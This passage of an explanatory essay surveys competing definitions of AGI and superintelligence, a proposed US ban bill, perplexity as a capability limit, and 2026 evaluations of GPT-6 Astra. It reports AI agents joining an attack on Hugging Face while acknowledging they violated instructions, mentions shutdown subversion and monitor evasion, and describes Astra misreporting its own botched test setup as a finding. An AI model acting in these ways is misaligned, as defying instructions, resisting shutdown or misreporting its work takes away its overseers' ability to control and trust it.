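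Journalists have also made Amodei's dates sound more certain than he did. Fortune (2026) reported him as writing in the January essay that AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two ...". He wrote that there was a decent chance of powerful AI in one to two years and a very strong chance in the next few. He also separates the arrival of powerful AI from its effects. Fortune (2026) reports that when Patel asked in February why Anthropic didn't spend more on computing, Amodei answered that he didn't know how many years would pass between the country of geniuses and the trillions in revenue.

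### Transformative AI

Other people define AI by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, needed to decide how much of its money to spend on the risks of AI, so he wanted a term for the AI that would matter most. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

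"Transformative AI" includes machines that could change the world without being general, which "AGI" leaves out. Karnofsky's examples include AI that can read the scientific literature, think of hypotheses and design experiments, and so speeds up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did. Such an AI might be unable to tell a joke or recognise a face. The change doesn't have to be good, and he counts a dramatic leap in surveillance as a possible case.

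This definition is hard to apply because nobody can confirm that AI is transformative until the transition has happened or is well advanced. Even then, it may be unclear which system counts as transformative. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, and James Watt patented a much more efficient one in 1769. Historians can argue about which engine, if either, precipitated the industrial revolution, but nobody could have answered that question by inspecting Newcomen's engine in 1712.

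Karnofsky saw that his definition left a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed one. AI is transformative under it if it meets any of three conditions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.

- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of total wages, without help and at about the cost of employing people.

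- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as surveillance systems or autonomous weapons might be.

Only the condition about jobs can be checked in advance, because it is a test of capability. It also avoids some of the problems with the definition in OpenAI's charter, because Karnofsky fixed the list of jobs at 2016, specified the cost, and let either jobs or wages be counted. In the small town where a system could do 40% of the work by hours but 60% by pay, the system would meet the condition when measured by wages, if it was cheap enough. Karnofsky admits that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other. For example, a system might be able to do most of the jobs of 2016 but change little because governments banned it.

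Later refinements mostly concern how large the change must be and what kind of change counts. Open Philanthropy published a note to stress how extreme a change it meant, because other people call much smaller things "transformative technologies" or a "fourth industrial revolution". The Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Transformative AI* lists effects on human well-being, the global economy, state power and international security. On that broader view, AI that let one government dominate all the others could be transformative even if economic growth stayed the same.

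Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Amodei, one of the three technical advisers he consulted most, later defined his own term, "powerful AI", by capability rather than by impact.

### Superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest" (as quoted by Karnofsky). This is a higher standard than Amodei's for powerful AI. A system slightly better than the best people in 70% of fields could be powerful AI, but it would not be a superintelligence.

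It is less clear whether millions of such systems working together would be a superintelligence. A country of geniuses that thinks 50 times as fast as we do could do a century of reasoning in two years, so it might well qualify if a group can count as an "intellect", but not if only a single mind can. Vinge would have called the individual geniuses weakly superhuman at most if they were merely faster than people. A superintelligence could also fail to meet Amodei's definition of powerful AI, for example if it were so large that it left no hardware for copies.

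Amodei doesn't think the difference matters much for the problems he cares about. In an interview quoted in *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, he doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at some of them than 100 million geniuses, because solving them eventually requires trying things in the real world. His 2024 essay uses the example of chaotic systems, such as three bodies orbiting one another. Small measurement errors grow so fast in these systems that even a vastly more intelligent AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people can.

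Amodei expects AI to keep getting smarter, and probably to help build its successors, but he thinks that factors other than intelligence will limit what it can achieve. Readers of that essay on LessWrong objected, in the comments on *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, that he pictures AI getting a little better than the best humans and then staying there for five to ten years, which is not quite fair. The better objection in those comments is that a much smarter system might find ways around the limits, for example by building robots that run experiments ten times as fast. Amodei accepts that intelligence will get around some of the limits over time, so the two sides disagree about how quickly and to what extent this will happen, a factual question that defining terms can't settle.

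### Why "AGI" now often means superintelligence

Some people now use "AGI" for something close to what Bostrom called superintelligence. One reason is a long-standing ambiguity in the term. In 2016 Wikipedia, as quoted by Karnofsky, defined AGI as a machine that could "successfully perform any intellectual task that a human being can". Here "a human being" could mean a typical person, who can write a decent letter and plan a holiday, or it could mean any human being, in which case the machine has to equal every expert at once, from topologists to chess grandmasters, and would be far more capable than any single person.

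Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* explicitly adopts the more demanding reading. It defines "full" AGI as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and states that no individual human has this kind of intelligence, only large groups of experts. Superintelligence then has to mean something beyond that, so its threshold rises too.

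AI's abilities are also uneven, so anyone who withholds the name "AGI" until the last weakness has gone will give it to a system that is already far above people at many things. Suppose that people score 100 on every skill, and that a system scores 50 on its worst skill and 400 on its best. If both scores double, the worst reaches the human level and the best reaches 800. In his January essay, Amodei called AI's progress fairly uniform across skills and suggested that the unevenness may not matter in the end. Uniform progress would remove the weaknesses sooner, but the strengths would still be above the human level.

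Expectations probably also play a part. For years people used "AGI" for the machine that would change everything. When a system seems to meet one of the older definitions but daily life goes on much as before, people naturally conclude that the real AGI must be something stronger. They are then defining AGI partly by its effects, though the term was supposed to describe capability, and they may not notice the change.

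## Whether a threshold is worth drawing

If the meaning of "AGI" can shift from the level of an ordinary adult to that of a superintelligence without its users noticing, one response is to define the term better, and another is to stop using it. Critics who would drop it have different reasons, so a reply to one critic often doesn't address another's objection.

### Whether anything is generally intelligent

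Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks human intelligence is specialised. If so, a machine that matched a person would not be general either. Majumdar supports a similar view with the "no free lunch" results of learning theory, which concern a learner that might face any possible task.

A small example shows how they work. Suppose a learner has to sort objects into two boxes, and each object is large or small, red or blue, and round or square. That makes eight kinds of object and 256 possible sorting rules. The learner is shown the right box for seven kinds and has to guess the eighth. Two of the 256 rules fit what it has seen, and they put the eighth kind in different boxes. Averaged over all 256 rules, every method of guessing is right half the time.

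People do better than a coin flip in real life because the world follows some rules far more often than others, and human brains suit those rules. So no mind is good at everything, but hardly anyone who uses the term AGI claims that one is. Most definitions require only the ability to do the range of things that people do. Legg and Hutter's definition covers every environment, but it avoids the problem by giving simple environments more weight.

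Majumdar's conclusion is narrower than LeCun's. Calling a system an AGI is "not false but undefined" until the speaker has named the tasks, how often each comes up, the measure of success and the budget of time, computing and tools. Even then, Majumdar proves, a very small change in the mix of tasks can reverse the verdict. Suppose the pass mark is 95%, and a system does every office task correctly but can't transcribe music. The system passes if music makes up 4.9% of the tasks and fails if it makes up 5.1%. But any pass mark has this weakness. Driving tests are useful even though a learner may fail because the route had one more roundabout than usual.

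Majumdar also proves that no computer program could correctly sort all systems into AGIs and non-AGIs, even with a complete definition. The result is related to the halting problem. Similarly, no program can determine for every program whether it will ever crash, but engineers still test aircraft software and accept strong evidence in place of certainty. The proof is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes that an AI will rebuild itself many times and certify each time that the new version is still an AGI.

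### Whether anything happens at the line

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), argue that no level of capability would set off sudden effects. They contrast AGI with the Manhattan Project's atomic bomb. The first bomb's explosion was unmistakable, and the war was over within two months. A company that announces AGI has no comparable event to point to, and the effects depend on how quickly people adopt the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slow.

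They seem right about the label. When Brockman welcomed the world to the AGI era, anyone deciding whether to buy Astra still had to find out what it could do and what it cost. The stronger claim, that no threshold matters, is harder to believe. The point at which AI can break into well-defended computers without help matters to everyone who owns one. But that threshold concerns a single ability, so it is a reason to watch particular abilities more closely and general ability less.

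A threshold can also be useful where nothing sudden happens. Nobody's judgement changes on their eighteenth birthday, but a country that holds elections has to set a voting age. Legislators pick one that is roughly right and easy to check. Governments that want to regulate the most capable AI also need a threshold, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI's effects won't be sudden.

### Who gains from the word

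The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that definitions of AGI vary in ways that mainly suit the finances of the people who say they are building it, or the mystique of a fringe ideology. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". Ilya Sutskever, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, led staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!" Hanna and Bender think the term is meant to inspire the awe that "AI" inspired before marketers overused it.

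Hanna and Bender think promises of AGI do real harm. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has suggested that people needn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Hanna and Bender also think such promises helped to motivate Stargate, a huge programme of AI data centres, and a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed. They advise anyone who hears such a promise to ask which social or political problem the speaker would like to paper over.

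This is good evidence that the term is useful to people who sell AI, but it doesn't show that the thing can't exist, just as a drug company's profits don't show whether its drug works. Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as proficient at one thing, "predicting words from other words". That confuses how developers train a model with what it can do afterwards, and later events have made it less plausible. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) lists an AI's solution of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, among the causes of the public's fear and excitement in late 2026.

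Another difficulty is that some of the people selling AI have turned against the term "AGI". Amodei avoids it. Altman has publicly questioned whether it is useful, while OpenAI continues to raise money on the promise of building AGI, as Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. Altman's doubts can also be read as salesmanship, since a company that has promised AGI might prefer to be vague about when it will deliver it. But if both using the term and dropping it count as salesmanship, nothing a company says could be evidence against the theory.

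Hanna and Bender's question about motives still matters, and Aguilera Briones expands it into a set of questions to ask before adopting a definition of AGI: who wrote it, what they stand to gain from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it later. A definition from an interested party may be correct, but it needs the same scrutiny as a safety standard written by the firm that has to follow it.

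### A contested concept

Aguilera Briones also tested, against several families of definition, the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under Morris and colleagues' levels, Hendrycks and colleagues' psychological test battery, and Chollet's learning efficiency. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. These results may not last, because the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025 and Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone. The families will probably continue to give different results, because they measure different things.

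The philosopher W. B. Gallie called a concept "essentially contested" if competent people go on applying it differently, however much they learn, because applying it is partly a form of praise. For example, two people can agree on every fact about how a country holds its elections and still dispute whether it is a democracy. Aguilera Briones thinks "AGI" partly fits this description, because people who call a machine intelligent are rating it, the concept has many components, and the rival parties know they disagree. Gallie also required the parties to share a model example, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether they do. The human mind is the obvious candidate, though LeCun would deny that it is general.

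If the fit is good enough, more evidence about what AI can do won't end the argument by itself. That describes the past few years fairly well, but it is less convincing as a long-range forecast, because a machine that beat every person at every task, including learning new ones, would satisfy nearly all the definitions. People might still argue over the word, but the disagreement would matter little.

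In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compared pursuing AGI to driving to the Bay Area. The region around San Francisco has no agreed border, but a driver leaving Chicago knows to head west, and knows on reaching Nevada that most of the drive is done. A vague word can work well as a direction, but it works less well near the edge. If someone has promised to pay the driver on arrival, the two of them need to agree beforehand whether Santa Cruz counts.

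Much of the disagreement in 2026 is about definitions, as in the Santa Cruz example. The best systems already meet some definitions but have some way to go to meet others, so lawmakers who use the term need to specify which definition they mean.

### A line in a bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted, so nobody outside could examine the wording. The bill has not become law.

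Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of artificial superintelligence, and a system has to meet only one. The first covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

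Sanders and Casar define "superintelligence" by human performance. This sets a much lower bar than Bostrom's definition, which requires an intellect that "greatly exceeds" people in virtually all domains. Their definition uses the word "match", as definitions of AGI do, so what they call superintelligence is close to AGI. The terms are also swapped in the other direction, since some people now say "AGI" and mean superintelligence.

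The summary also doesn't say which humans a system must match, what counts as a broad range, or how reliable the system must be. A prosecutor could argue that GPT-5.5 is already illegal because it matches professionals on most GDPval tasks, and the defence could point to its failures on the Remote Labor Index. If the prosecutor won, the permanent ban would cover the systems that the temporary pause seems meant for.

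Vagueness matters more in this bill than in a mission statement. A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution. American courts can strike down a criminal law if an ordinary person can't tell what it forbids. The sponsors would create a new federal agency, with a board of expert advisers, to write clearer rules. Many laws work this way, but the agency would still have to decide where to draw the threshold.

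The bill also targets "precursor" traits, which a system might have well before it was superintelligent. Common Dreams reports that the bill would prohibit programs able to subvert shutdown commands. But according to the sponsors' summary, the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, which suggests that a company could keep a system if it removed the capability.

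Lines like these can be drawn without deciding what intelligence is. A tester can order an agent to stop and see whether it does. But the trait could mean either being able to defy an order or having defied one. Any good programmer, human or machine, who controls the computer a program runs on can make the program ignore a shutdown command, so if the ability is enough, the trait probably covers every strong coding agent. It covers fewer if the agent must have defied an order. On either reading, some systems of 2026 have at least one dangerous trait from the list. According to Axios, more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and they acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions.

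Governments have also set thresholds by computing power. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A company can calculate that number before training starts, without having to define intelligence. The weakness of such a threshold is that training methods improve. If they became three times as efficient each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in one year would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later, and would fall below the threshold with the same abilities.

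### How perplexity works

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as a different measure of progress. OpenAI calls it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and that a company would have to demonstrate enough safeguards before it passed each one.

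Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen before, so lower is better. Before each word, the model gives a probability to every word that might come next. Suppose a passage has four words, and the model gave the words that actually came probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256. Turn that upside down and take the fourth root, because there are four words, and the perplexity is 4. In general, for n words,

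perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the word that came. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would score 2, and a perfect one would score 1.

Researchers usually quote the logarithm of this number, which is also the "loss" that the first stage of training reduces. In base 2, the logarithm is the average number of bits per word that a computer would need to store the passage with the model's help. The worse model's number is 4, so it would need 2 bits per word, or 8 for the four words. The better model's number is 2, so it would need 1 bit per word, or 4 in total. Predicting text better is therefore equivalent to compressing it into fewer bits.

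OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, based his case for the measure on this. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most modern AI techniques only harness the intelligence of a compressor trained on a very large body of data, though they may look like a collection of techniques for particular abilities. On that view, it makes sense to track the compressor. He published OpenAI's own figures, although competitors can use them to see where the company stands.

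According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 between the first and last of these models. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68.

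The decline has also sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, so companies that wanted a limit at 0.70 would have to agree on it quickly. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the bend in the curve is an artefact of the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data.

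### Whether perplexity could serve as a limit

A number to two decimal places is precise only for one set of text and one way of dividing it, though it looks much firmer than "a broad range of domains". Suppose a model gives the right four-letter word a probability of 1/16. Its perplexity is 16 per word but 2 per letter, because 2 is the fourth root of 16. For this reason, the notes *Perplexity of a probability distribution* warn against comparing models with different vocabularies. Companies could avoid this problem by agreeing to count per character, but the choice of text is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI tested its 13 models on code from its own codebase, which it is unlikely to share with its rivals.

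Perplexity also doesn't measure performance relative to people, although the limits are supposed to be defined that way. Nobody knows in advance which value corresponds to which degree of superiority over humans. Commenting on OpenAI's graph, Yudkowsky said in a remark quoted in the same blog post that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values. Even with a precise limit, such as a loss of 0.70, people would have only a vague idea of what they were allowing.

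A lower perplexity doesn't always mean more right answers, either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a model becomes more confident without becoming correspondingly more accurate, its perplexity gets worse. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. One gets nine right but always gives its choice a probability of 99.9%, and the other gets eight right and always gives its choice 80%. The more accurate model has a perplexity of about 2.0 and the less accurate one about 1.65, because a confident mistake raises perplexity sharply. Such effects matter less over millions of words, and loss has been a good guide to how strong a model will be after the first stage of training.

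Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made that last point himself. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool, published Anthropic's own curve and offered to collaborate. But he objected to basing a limit on loss, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises on problems and an automatic procedure strengthens whatever worked. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, report figures from the exchange for four OpenAI models.

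| Model | Loss after the first stage | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | about the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | about the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. GPT-4.5's better first stage took it 10 points above GPT-4o, while o3 gained 22 points with hardly any change in loss. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's graph also shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over much of that period, OpenAI's models rose from 27 to 57 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Pachocki argues that the later stages only harness intelligence that is already there. If so, better harnessing can add more capability than greater intelligence does, at least for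 a while, and a limit has to cover both.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. At almost no cost, a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less able. A crude way would be to have the model give 6% of its probability to a symbol that never occurs. Every real word would get 6% less, and log-perplexity would rise from 0.70 to 0.76, but the model would still rank the real words in the same order. An inspector would catch this at once but would find subtler changes harder to detect. Altman and Brockman's post does not say who the inspector would be.

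Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies barred from improving the first stage will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica reports that Anthropic also worries that companies could use the time below a limit to find better training methods, then jump well past the old limit as soon as somebody raised it.

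These are strong arguments against a limit on loss alone, but by Kaplan's own account, Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and stay below each until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Even a partial measure may improve on computing power. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, writing as Tenobrus, who isn't sure that perplexity is the right measure for pacing but prefers it to computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

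In *People must remain in control of the future*, the educational technologist Stephen Downes (2026) more dismissively called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism of the post is fair, since it names no first limit and no penalty for crossing one. But he is too harsh on the principle, because a limit that rises only when safeguards improve could still hold a company back for years.

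Kaplan would track three more things: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two are closer to what he fears, AI improving itself without human oversight, and neither requires a definition of human-level intelligence. But scoring a model's overall capability requires a list of tasks, so people would still disagree about which tasks to count.

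He also thinks these measures could work alongside a rule of Amodei's that needs no score. Landymore reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Two weeks may well be too short to discover what is wrong with a model, but anyone can check the wait against a calendar, as with the fixed dates that replaced the AGI clause in Microsoft's contract.

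## Whether the systems of 2026 count as AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within a week, some people were saying that AGI had arrived, while others who had seen the same test results were saying that it plainly hadn't.

### What the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia claimed

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told reporters "I think we're there" on AGI, but left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he didn't say yes. He answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

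He was vaguer still in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but it hadn't happened like that at all. He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This is largely a prediction about how people will use the term, and they could start calling a model AGI before or after it gains the relevant abilities.

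Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, congratulated OpenAI on X on 6 September, writing, "AGI has arrived." According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". OpenAI's own launch posts listed benchmark scores and did not use the term "AGI".

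Huang had made a similar announcement in March, but that time he defined AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). His September post didn't mention this test. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could pass it in theory, but that this would stay "a hypothetical" until an agent, or one person with a model, had built such a business.

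The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, therefore assessed Astra against tests that researchers had previously proposed. It also warned against crediting one system with the abilities of another. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable, unreleased model had generated the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it, so the proof is not evidence that Astra could have found it.

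### Older and rival verdicts

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that language models were already AGI, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can also learn to do an open-ended range of other tasks. Musser points out that brain damage can take away a person's language but leave their ability to play chess and do mathematics intact. Even if human reasoning can survive without language, a machine might still acquire reasoning by learning language.

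In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in a comment in *Nature* that the best language models already have human-level general intelligence. They saw no reason to require a machine to be an expert in everything or free of mistakes, since no person is.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in the same journal. In a longer version of the reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accept that models score well on benchmarks and have solved some open mathematical problems. They object that success at individual tasks, many of them well known, is not the same as intelligence as a whole. This objection is fair for exam questions, which may have been in a model's training data. It is weaker for open problems, because nobody had written down the answers, although skill at proving theorems may still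 be poor evidence of skill at other work, such as running a shop.

Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. If the standard is an ordinary educated adult, the first point doesn't count against calling Astra AGI, because an AGI need not do anything that Goertzel can't. The second point matters more, but he would have to say what would count as a creative spark.

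Another veteran of the field, Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, objects to how the models learn. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. Astra falls far short of this standard. Fried reports that OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on. Higher test scores would not answer Bach's objection, because it concerns what the model needed in training.

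Hassabis said in early 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years", which Todd takes to imply that it isn't here yet. Hassabis has long used the term for a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, so he wouldn't call a system AGI if it had even one lasting gap in those abilities.

In April, Todd wrote that models were worse than almost everyone at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, dealing with people trying to cheat them, and knowing how confident to be. He also wrote that they often failed at simple web navigation and couldn't match children at *Pokémon*.

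Parts of that list were soon out of date. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October the best models were winning more than 90% of runs of *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game that models had struggled to beat six months earlier. These aren't the tests Todd had in mind, but anyone who repeats his verdict needs to recheck his reasons.

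### Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The most striking support for Brockman's claim came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games, played without instructions, that grew out of Chollet's work. Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

With each request, Astra receives the state of the game, reasons about it and replies with an action. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, discards this reasoning between requests and keeps only any notes Astra writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's system to preserve the reasoning between requests and compress it when it gets long.

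Astra took good notes, inventing a shorthand for each game. For example, "rotate=(49,18)" recorded the position of the rotation control. But the notes were a poor substitute for the reasoning itself. ARC Prize ran Astra at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much it thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
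| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting when its reasoning was preserved, but less than two-thirds of the available score without it, even at maximum effort. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run, because Astra could reuse work it had already done.

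ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it compares all companies on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way too. For a comparison with people, though, the higher score seems fairer, because the standard harness wipes a model's memory after each move and gives it its own notes, while the human players kept their memories throughout.

Those players were about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. For each level, ARC Prize calculated the median number of actions among the people who finished it. At maximum effort and with its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after machines could finish the games. By Chollet's reasoning, the number of actions matters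 more than the score, because it measures how much experience a player needs in order to learn.

ARC Prize nevertheless declines to call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system had this ability. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Walsh, one of the experts in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, adds that the benchmark measures only one part of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is general.

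Even if all this is true, the result should arguably change some minds, since it refutes anyone who argued before September that models couldn't learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as people. It is still unclear whether models can keep improving over many attempts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July, before Astra's release, that they struggled to do so on EBR-bench, a benchmark based on a complex board game. Learning a game's rules while playing it may be a rather different ability from getting better at the game over weeks.

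### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Staff graded the results by hand, by the standards they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% on a task means Epoch could hand it over to the model.

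*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led in October, both averaging 65%. The models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so the score doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job. In one pilot experiment, Astra had to test other models and limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every submission if a person had made it.

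*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts.

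The 17-point difference between two models with similar benchmark scores suggests that benchmarks are an unreliable guide to ability at work. Performance also varies between benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the original Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

Epoch's result also has limits. All the tasks come from one research organisation, and the people who graded them had a personal stake in whether a machine could do their jobs. More importantly, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably in one try most of the time, so the test kept only tasks that had not yet been automated. If they keep removing every task that a model passes, the remaining list will never include a pass, however much of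 Epoch's work models can do. A fairer summary of October's results would be that the best model could do about one task in twelve.

Epoch's standard is also demanding. A well-educated adult without relevant training would probably fail most of these tasks too. Epoch's results are therefore good evidence that models don't outperform professionals, but they do little to show that models fall short of ordinary people.

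A newer benchmark, *GDPx*, has the same problem to a greater degree. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose 11 fields where they expect AI to earn the most, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and found that the best model scored 12%. This score can't show whether models outperform people unless we also know how people score on the same tasks, and few people could do well in both chip design and law.

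Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, tried GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, on an everyday task: moving his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he told Roytburg that he had to supervise it for three hours. He concluded that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". A single test is weak evidence, but this one illustrates why autonomy is a separate requirement from skill.

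### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

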